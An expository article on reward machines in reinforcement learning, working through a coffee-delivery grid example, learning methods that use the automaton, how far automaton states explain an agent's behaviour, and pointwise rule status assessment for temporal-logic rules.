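# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent by the state of its reward automaton

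## Reward machines and how their state is tracked

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that records which steps of a task an agent has completed and gives reward accordingly. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the idea, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes it as an established mechanism for long tasks in which reward is rare. People can give the automaton's states names such as "fetch the coffee", so researchers often present the current state as a readable account of what the agent is trying to do. How informative this account is depends on what the state is and what computes it.

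In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, say, or a character in a game) acts in an environment. At every step it takes an action, ends up in a new situation and receives a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, now usually a neural network, which gives each action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for the seventh action is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ at the start, and the same reward for the ninth action only 0.43, so the agent does better by earning it sooner.

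### Why fetching coffee takes memory

In a simple example, an agent moves left, right, up or down one cell at a time on a grid. It starts at (2,1), and its task is to bring coffee to the office at (−3,−1). It picks up the coffee by stepping on (0,0). The map simplifies the office map in the 2018 paper, which also has walls, mail and decorations that break when stepped on. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for everything else. It observes only its own coordinates.

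The coordinates alone determine neither the reward nor the right action. Stepping into (−3,−1) gives a reward of 1 if the run has passed through (0,0) and 0 if it has not. At (−1,0), an agent without coffee should go right and an agent with coffee should go left, but a policy given only the coordinates cannot distinguish the two cases. Standard learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the present situation and action are enough to determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. A reward that depends on earlier history, as this one does, is non-Markovian.

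Adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the coordinates could patch the problem, but Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides, that this means changing the description of the environment for each task. A reward machine provides the missing memory in a standard form.

### Events, labels and the definition

The automaton never reads coordinates. It reads events, things such as "coffee picked up" that somebody has decided are relevant, and a labelling function determines which events are occurring. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the finite set of events, $S$ for the situations and $A$ for the actions. The labelling function is then

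$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

The labelling function takes the situation before a step, the action and the situation after it, and returns the set of events that occur at that step. On the coffee map, the set of possible events is $\mathcal{P}$ = {coffee, office}. The function returns {coffee} when the agent arrives at (0,0), {office} when it arrives at (−3,−1), and the empty set everywhere else. In the original version, the label depended only on the new situation. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) widened the function so that an event could also be a change, such as a movement.

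The user must write this function anew for each environment and task, which Krug and Neider count as a main obstacle to using reward machines. It takes two lines of code on a grid, but on a robot it may be a trained model that processes camera images. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most research assumes the labels are always right.

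The formal definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment that appeared in a journal in 2022. A simple reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$ over the events $\mathcal{P}$, where:

- $U$ is a finite set of states and $u_0 \in U$ is the initial one;
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, separate from $U$, at which the task ends;
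- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the current events;
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which gives the reward for that step.

This version is called "simple" because $\delta_r$ returns a number. In the general version, it returns a reward function that can also take the situation and the action into account. The general version is needed for the same paper's simulated running robot, which incurs a small penalty for the force it applies at each step. Definitions vary a little from paper to paper. Parac and colleagues' definition, for example, has exactly one accepting state, for success, and one rejecting state, for failure beyond repair.

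Two states and a terminal state are enough for the coffee task. In $u_0$, "fetch the coffee", the event *coffee* leads to $u_1$ with reward 0. In $u_1$, "deliver the coffee", the event *office* leads to the terminal state $u_2$, "done", with reward 1. Any other event in either state leaves the automaton where it is and gives reward 0.

A reward machine has a finite set of states, so its memory is finite. A reward that depends only on the present situation and action needs a single state. Reward machines can also express sequences, loops and steps that can be done in either order, but they need an extension to express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited some cell.

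### Seven steps on the coffee map

The shortest route takes three moves to the coffee and four more to the office. Here is one such run, starting at (2,1) with the automaton in $u_0$.

| Step | Move | Cell reached | Event | Automaton state after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | (1,1) | none | $u_0$, fetch the coffee | 0 |
| 2 | left | (0,1) | none | $u_0$, fetch the coffee | 0 |
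| 3 | down | (0,0) | coffee | $u_1$, deliver the coffee | 0 |
| 4 | left | (−1,0) | none | $u_1$, deliver the coffee | 0 |
| 5 | left | (−2,0) | none | $u_1$, deliver the coffee | 0 |
| 6 | left | (−3,0) | none | $u_1$, deliver the coffee | 0 |
| 7 | down | (−3,−1) | office | $u_2$, done | 1 |

The column of events is the trace of the run. A trace fully determines the sequence of automaton states, which Parac and colleagues call the traversal. Here the traversal is $u_0, u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_2$, including the state before the first move. The automaton changes state twice in seven steps. Picking up the coffee gives no reward, but it changes the reward for reaching the office.

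Now suppose the agent goes to the office first, along the top row and then down, without touching (0,0). This also takes seven moves. The label at the end is {office}, but this event does not change the state in $u_0$, so the automaton stays in "fetch the coffee" and the reward is 0. The agent must then walk four cells to the coffee and four back, and it receives the reward of 1 at step 15. Discounted to the start, that reward is worth about 0.23.

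Drawing up transitions by hand gets tedious for longer tasks, so many researchers write the task in linear temporal logic instead, which adds the time operators *next*, *until*, *eventually* ($\Diamond$) and *always* ($\Box$) to ordinary logic. The coffee task is $\Diamond(\text{coffee} \land \Diamond\,\text{office})$, "eventually coffee, and from then on eventually office". Camacho and colleagues give the example of never going near a zombie, which is $\Box \neg \text{near\_zombie}$. Software can turn many such formulas into a finite automaton, and adding rewards to its transitions makes it a reward machine. The automaton can be very large, however. For the version of the logic that deals with finite runs, Alechina and Logan give a worst case in which its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

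### What computes the state, and what gets to see it

At each step the automaton moves from $u$ to

$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$$

and the policy appears nowhere in this expression. It can influence the automaton only through the events that its actions bring about.

The code that Toro Icarte and colleagues released tracks the automaton's state in a wrapper, a layer of software around the environment, in the file *rm_environment.py*. The wrapper executes each action, calls `get_events` to obtain the events that currently hold, advances the automaton and returns the automaton's reward, ignoring any reward from the environment itself. The neural network takes no part in this, so the tracking would work equally well with a policy that moves at random. A random walker that reaches (0,0) puts the automaton into "deliver the coffee" just as a trained agent does.

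As a design choice, the wrapper also appends the automaton state to the policy's input, as a row of digits with a 1 in the place of the current state and 0 elsewhere. On the coffee map, the input would be (2, 1, 1, 0) at the start and (0, 0, 0, 1) on reaching the coffee. This removes the ambiguity at (−1,0), since the policy now receives a different input with coffee than without it. The reward is again Markovian over pairs of situation and automaton state, so ordinary learning methods apply. Adding the automaton state can also make up for things the agent cannot see. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues tested agents that could see only the room they were in, in a world where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. A four-state machine, supplied as an input, can record whether a cookie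 exists and what the agent has learned about its location.

Other designs withhold the automaton state from the agent. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) shows the agent every symbol that drives the automaton but never the state, which only the experimenter tracks, to test whether the network infers the state on its own. The agents in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) also rely on memory inside their own networks, and the paper uses reward machines only to analyse the tasks. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate approach in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, giving the policy sequences of logical formulas constructed from the task's automaton. A viewer could not tell from a display of the current automaton state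 which of these designs was running.

### Flat and hierarchical learning

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to treat each pair $(s,u)$ as a single state and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the expected discounted reward after action $a$, and after each step moves it slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the next pair. This produces a flat policy, a single rule $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ that chooses actions directly.

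This wastes a good deal of experience, and the main improvement in the 2020 paper addresses that. Suppose the agent has no coffee and happens to step down from (−3,0) into the office. What really happened teaches it little, since the automaton stays in $u_0$ and the reward is 0. But the software has $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ to hand, so it can calculate what the same step would have brought in $u_1$: a reward of 1 and the end of the task. It feeds both versions to the learner. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an estimate that starts at 0, the value of "down" at (−3,0) in state $u_1$ jumps to 0.5, although the agent has never delivered a coffee in its life. In general, each real step $(s,a,s')$ yields one replayed experience for every automaton state $\bar u$:

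$$\{\langle s, \bar u, a, \delta_r(\bar u, L(s,a,s')), s', \delta_u(\bar u, L(s,a,s')) \rangle \mid \bar u \in U\}$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences. The trick is sound because a step down is a step down, with or without coffee. Where the agent sees only part of the environment it can go wrong, because a given observation may be possible in one automaton state and impossible in another, and replaying it in both then biases the estimates. For fully observable problems small enough to store every estimate in a table, the method provably converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action everywhere. With neural networks there is no such guarantee. (The 2018 algorithm did much the same with a separate value function for each automaton state. Nothing above those functions selects a subgoal, so that design too is flat for present purposes.)

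A hierarchical policy has a sub-policy for each transition in the automaton, which learns to bring that transition about, and an upper level that learns which sub-policy to run. Transitions from a state to itself could also have sub-policies, but the experiments did not include them. Once selected, a sub-policy keeps control until the automaton state changes or the episode ends. It receives the ordinary reward, plus a bonus if the automaton makes the intended transition or an adjustable penalty if it makes a different one. The coffee task needs only two sub-policies. If the agent must bring both coffee and mail, in either order, it needs five, and the upper level can learn to start with whichever item is closer. The upper level's choice is on record while the agent acts, which matters for any statement about the subgoal the agent is pursuing, because a flat policy has no such record.

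The hierarchical method can settle on a suboptimal policy, even in small tabular problems, because each sub-policy learns to complete its own transition as soon as possible, regardless of the effect on the rest of the task. If there are two places to get coffee, for example, the agent goes to the nearer one even when using the other would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

### Built for faster learning

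Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that reward machines could make learning more efficient. A programmer writes the reward function but usually hides the code from the agent, which then has to discover by trial and error what the programmer already knew. A reward machine exposes the function's structure so that the learning algorithm can use it.

The later experiments support this. Replayed experience and the hierarchical method both beat the plain method in every domain that Toro Icarte and colleagues tried. The hierarchical agents often learned faster at first, but replay reached the best policies in all but one experiment. The gap was widest with a simulated running robot, which had to shuttle between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Replay averaged nine laps and the hierarchical method about six, while the plain method was still no better than random after 30 million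 steps, which took more than three days of computation. However, the extra updates make the other two methods take much longer to run. On a set of ten Minecraft-like tasks, the average run took 1.3 minutes with the plain method, 49 with replay and 62 with the hierarchical method.

The 2018 paper and its successor use the states to divide up the learning problem, not to explain an agent's behaviour. Their algorithms do not use the states' readable names, so renaming $u_1$ from "deliver the coffee" to "water the plants" would not change the policy the agent learns.

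## What the automaton state is claimed to explain

The state names are for human readers, and papers differ on what readers should learn from them. Some claims are about the task, while others are about the agent performing it and need much more support.

### Claims about the task

The modest claim is that a reward machine is a readable description of what earns reward. *FORM* (2025), which extends reward machines with first-order logic, describes them as "expressive and interpretable specifications". *RM-VLM* (2026), which is about building the machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, uses almost the same words. Anyone can check this by reading the machine, without running an agent.

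Krug and Neider make a somewhat stronger claim for their symbolic reward machines. They write that the machine learned in their main example gives the user "a step for step explanation for the task" and shows what the agent needs to do. In that example, a robot must visit one office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Symbolic reward machines replace events with conditions on the raw observation, such as $x \geq 2 \land x < 3$, so nobody has to write a labelling function. The software can also learn the machine during training, starting from a single state. Whenever the current machine's reward differs from the environment's, the software stores the run and searches for a machine with as few states as possible that fits all the stored runs.

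That wording suits the method because the software fits the machine only to the rewards. If the user supplies suitable conditions and the agent explores without limit, the software converges to a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one. Two agents that behave quite differently would lead to equivalent machines, provided both explored enough.

### Claims about the agent

*Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, makes claims of both sorts about its method, DeepSynth. The method trains agents on tasks whose steps nobody has specified, such as the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The character must climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, go down a second ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key, which earns 100 points. Opening a door then earns another 300. Image software detects the objects on the screen,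 and an event occurs when the character's pixels overlap one of them. A solver uses traces of the agent's exploration to build what the paper calls a "human-interpretable automaton", which has seven states for this game.

The paper adds that an observer can use the automaton to "interpret the solution computed by deep RL in a high-level manner". Its example is a transition straight from the start to the rope. The agent had found a way to skip the first ladder, a shortcut that is not obvious even to a human player.

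The transitions come from exploration, though, and the trained policy may not use all of them. In a Minecraft-like task in which the agent must bring wood to a craft table, three states would be enough, but DeepSynth built six because it treated every event that came before the reward as necessary. The larger automaton contains several routes to the reward, and the agent abandons the poorer ones with further training. An observer has to watch the sequence of states in an actual run to find out which route the trained agent takes.

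Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, make the plainest claim about the agent. They give a task description to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o. The model writes the reward machine, the Python code that detects each event and a short instruction for every state. In a task called DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. The model produced this machine:

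| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | the agent holds the key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | the door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_1$ | the agent no longer holds the key | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
| $u_2$ | the agent is on the green square | $u_3$ | 1.0 |

The software then turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z_u)$, receives the situation, $s$, and the embedding of the current state's instruction, $z_u$. Rewriting "pick up the key" as "water the plants" would therefore change the input to this agent's policy. The paper describes this as "making it aware of its active sub-goal", and ends by looking forward to agents with "competent, generalizable, and interpretable behavior".

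"Aware" here means that the policy has the description as an input. In the supporting experiment, agents trained on up to ten tasks at once kept a high success rate when they had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. Agents with only the rewards struggled, and those with only the embeddings learned little. So the input helps one policy learn several tasks, but the experiment did not test whether a person who reads the instruction can tell what the agent is doing.

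Some claims of this kind do not rely on the automaton. In *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a robot to grasp a peg, take it to a hole and insert it. They encode the task's formula with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and use the network's internal weights and gradients to see which parts of the formula influence it. Their explanation is drawn from inside the trained system, whereas an automaton state is tracked outside it.

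In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. The survey places reward machines among methods that make the agent's environment and rewards readable, but describes this work as "not directly focused on explainability". It places DeepSynth among policies that people can understand from their form. This seems generous, because the survey's own definition requires that a reader can explain every decision of such a policy by looking at it. DeepSynth uses a separate neural network for each automaton state to turn screen images into moves, so an observer can see which network is in control but not why it produced a jump.

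### Four things a state might convey

Short definitions of the automaton state differ in whether they describe the agent's past progress or its present sub-goal. For Parac and colleagues, the state encodes "how far the agent has advanced toward the goal". In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the states "determine the level of completion of a given task". Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, call the state a "memory of which subgoals have been completed". These three definitions describe what the agent has already done, while *ARM-FM* refers to the "active sub-goal".

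The coffee map helps distinguish the possible meanings. Suppose the agent has picked up the coffee, the automaton is in $u_1$ ("deliver the coffee"), and the agent moves left from (−1,0).

| What the state might convey | In this case | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| What has been done | The agent has picked up the coffee | The events so far |
| What remains to be done | The agent must still reach the office | The events so far and the rules of the task |
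| What the agent is now trying to do | It is heading for the office | The course that the policy is following |
| Why it took this action | It went left because it has coffee to deliver | Whatever in the policy produced the move |

It is easy to confuse what the agent has done with what remains, because the coffee task has only one route through its states. If the task also accepted tea, a single state called "deliver the drink" would cover both drinks, showing what remains but not which drink the agent is carrying. The automaton also doesn't record events that make no difference to later rewards, such as a visit to the office without coffee. In the smallest automaton for a task, two histories lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation would bring the same rewards after either history.

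Neither of these facts establishes what the agent is trying to do. The run that fetched the coffee first and the run that went to the office first both began at (2,1) with two moves to the left. The automaton was in "fetch the coffee" throughout those moves in both runs, although one agent was on its way to the coffee and the other was about to walk past it.

Explaining a particular action requires still more. From (2,1), left and down both begin a three-move route to the coffee. "Fetch the coffee" might explain why the agent did not go up or right, but not why it preferred left to down.

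### How a state can encode what remains

An automaton state can express exactly what remains to be done. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) show how in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. They train a single policy to carry out many tasks, each written as a formula in linear temporal logic. Traditional software for turning such a formula into an automaton only numbers the states. Newer software labels each state with logical formulas that describe "which subgoals remain to be achieved from here on".

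The main part of the label is the original formula, updated for the events so far. This updating is known as formula progression. Write $\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi)$ for what is left of the formula $\varphi$ after the events $\sigma$. Since "eventually $\psi$" can come true now or later, the rule for it is

$$\text{prog}(\sigma, \Diamond\psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \lor \Diamond\psi$$

The coffee task starts with the label $\varphi_0 = \Diamond(\text{coffee} \land \Diamond\,\text{office})$. When the agent picks up the coffee, the first half of the bracket becomes true and the second half is still outstanding:

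$$\text{prog}(\{\text{coffee}\}, \varphi_0) = (\text{true} \land \Diamond\,\text{office}) \lor \varphi_0 = \Diamond\,\text{office}$$

The last step is valid because any run that satisfies $\varphi_0$ eventually reaches the office. When the agent then enters the office, $\Diamond\,\text{office}$ becomes *true* and nothing remains to be satisfied. If it enters the office without coffee, the bracketed part is false and the label stays at $\varphi_0$. The three labels correspond to $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ and follow from the formula, so nobody has to name the states.

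For tasks that never end, the label includes a second formula that tracks the current round. This formula is needed because a robot that must visit a red zone again and again, for example, has the same task remaining after every visit.

These formulas label the states exactly, but the policy receives only approximate numbers that the software calculates from them. For example, a robot may have to visit a red zone at some point and eventually settle in a yellow zone for good. Abate and colleagues treat the two requirements as true-or-false statements and calculate the share of possible combinations that make the whole formula true. This share is one in four when both requirements are outstanding and one in two after a visit to the red zone. The software therefore gives the event "red" a value of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, while "yellow" gets 0 for now. The measure is crude because it also assigns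 0.25 to "visit red at some point and never visit red", which is impossible.

How the software encodes the label greatly affects the agent's success rate. An earlier method, LTL2Action, tracks the same remaining formula on tasks that end, but encodes it differently. In a grid world where the agent had to reach letters in order while always avoiding one of them, LTL2Action succeeded in 12% of runs and the new method in 91%, although both policies had access to the same information about what remained of the task.

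Another experiment in the paper shows why the next subgoal alone may not explain a choice. An agent must fetch a parcel and then, depending on the task, a hammer or a wrench. One-way conveyor belts lead into the rooms, so the agent cannot turn back if it picks the wrong room. A policy given only the next subgoal, the parcel, can succeed at most half the time. The policy given the whole remaining task soon learned to choose the right room. The full label would help an observer make sense of that choice, but the caption "fetch the parcel" would not.

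### The best case for reading the state

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's networks take in four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, at every decision, while the automaton reduces everything relevant that happened before to one of seven states. The full automata for the letter-avoiding tasks are far larger, averaging more than 1,000 states, but Abate and colleagues' software had to construct only about seven states per run.

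People can also look up how each part is defined. In *ARM-FM*, the event "the agent holds the key" is one line of Python that checks whether the agent is carrying a key. Because people can read the machine, they can correct it. The foundation model's first machine for a related task did not account for the agent dropping the key, and a person had the missing transition added. People probably could not correct a trained network this way.

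The strongest argument rests on the state's role in decisions. Li and colleagues explain that, if the labels are right, an agent that knows its current situation needs nothing from its history beyond the automaton state to choose optimally. On the coffee map, every route from $u_0$ to a reward passes through the coffee, and delay makes the reward worth less. An optimal agent in $u_0$ therefore heads straight for the coffee, and an observer is right to say that it is fetching the coffee. The argument is weaker for an agent that is still not optimal after training.

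In some designs, the automaton state also clearly helps produce the behaviour. Hasanbeig and colleagues first tried feeding the state to a single network, in several numerical forms, and got poor results. They then gave each state its own network. In DeepSynth, a different network takes control when the state changes.

The usual alternative is a recurrent network, which builds its own memory as a list of unlabelled numbers that it updates at every step. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the agent's shortcut to the rope would have been difficult to discover there. Researchers can sometimes extract a small automaton from a trained recurrent network, and Saulières describes two methods for doing so. A reward machine makes this step unnecessary, but it models the task, whereas an extracted automaton models the network's behaviour.

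### From the state to a reason

An explanation can fit an agent's behaviour without reporting what produced it, which makes it plausible but not faithful. For example, a policy might ignore the automaton state and always go left at (−1,0). When the agent arrives there with coffee, the display shows "deliver the coffee" and the agent moves towards the office. The explanation "It went left because it had coffee to deliver" sounds right but is false, because this agent would have gone left without coffee too.

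The usual categories of explanation do not determine whether a reward machine is faithful. In a survey, Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanations, in which the policy is readable by design, from post-hoc ones, which researchers produce after training. Saulières also allows readable reward functions to count as intrinsic. This stretches the term, because a person can fully understand a reward function without knowing what policy a particular training run produced.

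Getting from "the automaton is in state S" to "the agent is doing this because it seeks G" takes five premises:

1. The state is correct and the reader understands its name. The labelling function has detected the right events, and "deliver the coffee" means the same to the reader as it does in the machine.
2. The state singles out one subgoal. Both unfinished states of the coffee task do. In the *ARM-FM* machine for a task called KeyCorridor, however, two different events advance the task once the agent has the key: reaching a purple door and opening a red one.
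3. The agent's behaviour until the next event is directed at that subgoal. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained simulated robots to move objects, the first version of the rewards led to agents that grasped the object and then failed to take it to its destination. A person had to adjust the rewards.
4. The policy's choices depend on the state. In the same situation but a different automaton state, the policy would act differently wherever the task calls for it.
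5. A reader can use the information, for instance to predict the agent's next move or to notice that something has gone wrong.

Weaker claims about the agent have to meet fewer conditions. A report on the status of the task needs only a correct state with a clear name. A claim about what the agent is pursuing also needs a single subgoal and behaviour directed at it. Saying that the agent acts as it does because of the state requires the policy's choices to depend on the state. Only tests on human readers can show whether the explanation is useful to them.

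## Reporting task status at each moment of a run

Rule status assessment describes an agent's progress in more detail than the name of an automaton state does. It takes rules written in linear temporal logic and classifies each one, at any step of a run, as in progress, fulfilled, irrelevant or broken. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) introduced the method for autonomous agents in general, and *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) first applied it to reinforcement learning. The software needs only the rules and the trace of a run, so it works the same way whether a flat policy, a hierarchical policy or a person is in control.

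### Four statuses

Each assessment covers a stretch of the run, from a starting step $t_0$ to the last step. Write $\rho^{t_0\ldots}$ for the trace of that stretch, and $\rho^{t_0\ldots} \models \varphi$ if the rule $\varphi$ is true of it. At a step $t$ within the stretch, the rule is:

- *violated* if it is false of the stretch, $\rho^{t_0\ldots} \not\models \varphi$;
- *active* if it is true of the stretch, its precondition holds, and its truth still depends on what happens from $t$ onwards;
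- *satisfied* if it is active at $t$ and either $t$ is the last step or the rule is no longer active at $t+1$;
- *inactive* if it is true of the stretch but neither active nor satisfied at $t$.

A rule can be "inactive" either because it has already been satisfied or because its precondition does not hold. "Eventually deposit the sample" is inactive once the robot has deposited the sample, and "if it is raining, stop" is inactive in dry weather. Only if–then rules have a real precondition, which is the "if" part.

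Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. In an eight-step run, it picks up the key at step 3 and opens the door at step 7. The rule "eventually open the door", $\Diamond\,\text{door}$, then has these statuses, counted from the start of the run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | none | none | key | none | none | none | door | none |
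| Status | active | active | active | active | active | active | satisfied | inactive |

The software looks for the first step at which the door opens. The rule is active up to that step, and nothing afterwards can affect whether it is true. If the door never opens, the rule is violated at all eight steps.

An "always" rule is active at every step of a run that obeys it, but if the run breaks the rule even once, the rule is violated at every step. For example, if a robot's battery runs flat at step 90, the rule "battery always above 10%" is already violated at step 1. To find out when the run broke the rule, the user has to look at the parts of the rule.

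### The formula tree and interactive queries

The software splits each rule into a tree. For "always, if the agent gets the key, it eventually opens the door", $\Box(\text{key} \to \Diamond\,\text{door})$, the tree has five nodes: the whole rule, the if–then statement inside it, "key", "eventually door" and "door". The software works upwards from the single events and calculates each node's statuses from those of its parts, with a separate procedure for each logical operator. It repeats this for every starting step because a part of a rule may become relevant only midway through a run.

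This produces many statuses. An eight-step run has 36 pairs of starting step and queried step, so the five nodes have 180 statuses in total. A run of 3,400 steps has about 5.8 million pairs for each node.

Brindise and colleagues therefore developed an interactive version, in which the user gives only a step and a depth of explanation. The software reports each rule's status at that step and then assesses the rule's parts. If the rule is active or satisfied, the software assesses the parts from the queried step onwards. If the rule was satisfied earlier, the software starts from that earlier step, and if the rule is violated, it starts from the beginning of the run.

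The coffee task shows why depth matters. In the seven-step run described earlier, the agent picked up the coffee at step 3 and reached the office at step 7. Suppose the user asks about step 5, with the rule $\Diamond(\text{coffee} \land \Diamond\,\text{office})$. The software goes through three levels:

1. The whole rule is inactive and was satisfied at step 3. At that step the agent had the coffee, and it was already true of the run that the agent would later reach the office.
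2. The part in brackets, assessed from step 3, is also inactive and was satisfied at step 3.
3. "Coffee" was satisfied at step 3, and "eventually office" is active.

Only the third level matches the reward machine's "deliver the coffee". A reader who stopped at the first level would think the agent had finished the task two steps earlier. Brindise and Langbort describe a similar case, in which an agent crosses a muddy yard, enters a house at step 8 and washes at step 11. The rule "if eventually inside, eventually wash" is satisfied at step 0, a result they call "less intuitive".

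### Tracking training in Treasure Hunt

Brindise and colleagues tested the method on Treasure Hunt, a small grid game. The agent earns 50 for collecting a key, 50 for opening a door and 100 for reaching a treasure chest, which is accessible only once the door is open. The researchers saved the policy after each training iteration and ran each saved policy 100 times.

Developers usually track training with a curve of average reward, which does not show how the agent earned that reward. An average of 50 could mean that every run collects the key and gets no further, or that one run in four completes the hunt and the others achieve nothing. The researchers plotted when the agent satisfied "eventually key", "eventually door" and "eventually chest", and in what share of runs. These plots helped explain the reward curve, which rose noticeably at iterations 20 and 45. The agent began to open the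 door at iteration 20. It first reached the chest at iteration 24 and did so more often after iteration 35.

The researchers then examined the rule $\Box(\text{key} \to \Diamond\,\text{door})$. A run in which the agent never reaches the key obeys this rule trivially, so they recorded both when the agent first reached the key and when it then opened the door. They plotted 25 runs each for iterations 20 and 40. At iteration 20, the agent never reached the key in four runs, and it opened the door after reaching the key in only one of the others, at step 24. Counting the runs that obeyed the rule would therefore have given five instead of one. At iteration 40, the agent completed the key-then-door task in 11 of the 25 runs, and in seven of those it took no more than 10 steps from the key to the door. An increase from one to 11 is unlikely to be due to chance.

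The individual runs also show why, at iteration 32, the agent seemed to reach the chest sooner, on average, than it opened the door. The two averages came from different sets of runs. The agent reached the chest in only two of the 100 runs, at around step 26. In most of the runs where it had a key, it did not open the door until step 25 or much later.

If the event labels are right, these results show when the agent completed each subtask and how that changed with training. The short times at iteration 40 suggest that the trained agent often took a fairly direct route from the key to the door. This is inferred from the timing, and comparing these times with those of an agent that moves at random would strengthen the evidence.

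### Querying a Minecraft run

The second demonstration used VPT, a large neural network that learned to play Minecraft mainly from videos of people playing. Brindise and colleagues applied the interactive version to a 3,400-step run and queried it at five of those steps. Each query took 2.45 seconds on average.

They wrote five rules. Four describe the order in which the game lets a player obtain things, such as "no cobblestone until the player has a wooden pickaxe". The fifth sets the goal of eventually collecting iron ore or coal.

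At step 400, the agent had no crafting table and so could not make tools. It made a wooden pickaxe at step 592. At step 600, the rule "no stone pickaxe until the player has cobblestone and a stick" was still active, and its parts showed that the agent had a stick but no cobblestone. The display marks the cobblestone as "violated", which for a single event means only that it is absent at that step. At step 1,000, the agent had met the conditions for a stone pickaxe but had not yet found coal or iron.

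A user who knows the rules can get this information without searching through the video, but the researchers had not yet studied how useful it is in practice. The first four rules describe Minecraft's mechanics, so their statuses show which tools the agent can make, not what it is trying to do.

### A status fixed in hindsight

The goal of collecting coal or iron was active at all five queried steps. By definition, a rule can be active only if the whole run satisfies it, so the agent must have collected one of them after step 1,000. If the run had ended at step 1,000, the goal would have been violated at step 400 as well, even though the agent would have acted the same way up to step 400.

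A reward machine works differently. Write $L_i$ for the set of events at step $i$ and $T$ for the last step. The automaton state after step $t$ and the status of a rule at step $t$, counted from the start of the run, depend on different parts of the trace:

$$u_t = f(L_1, \ldots, L_t) \qquad \text{status}_t = g(t;\, L_1, \ldots, L_T)$$

A second run is identical to the eight-step run above up to step 5, including the key pickup at step 3, but the agent then wanders and never opens the door. At step 5, "eventually open the door" is active in the first run and violated in the second. A reward machine with the states "fetch the key", "open the door" and "done" is in "open the door" at step 5 in both runs.

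This does not matter when developers compare saved policies, because the runs are already over. But someone watching a run in progress cannot know the status at step 5, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Brindise and colleagues recommend the interactive version for observing an agent at runtime, but list its dependence on complete runs as a limitation.

Other methods assess a rule using only the events so far. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) presents one for checking business processes as they run. A rule is permanently satisfied or violated if no later event can change the result, and temporarily satisfied or violated otherwise. The software determines which of these four verdicts applies from the current state of a single automaton, so two runs with the same past always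 get the same verdict.

Brindise's group has since developed its own method for following a run as it unfolds. Brindise's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Local and diverse explanations for autonomous systems*, presents rule status assessment as a diagnostic for finished runs and adds the live method as a second tool. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes the live method in full. It marks a rule "true" or "false" only if every possible continuation of the run would lead to the same answer, and otherwise normally leaves it "open".

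| Method | First run, step 5 | Second run, step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | "open the door" | "open the door" |
| Rule status assessment | active | violated |
| Business-process monitoring | temporarily violated | temporarily violated |
| Live progress tracking | open | open |

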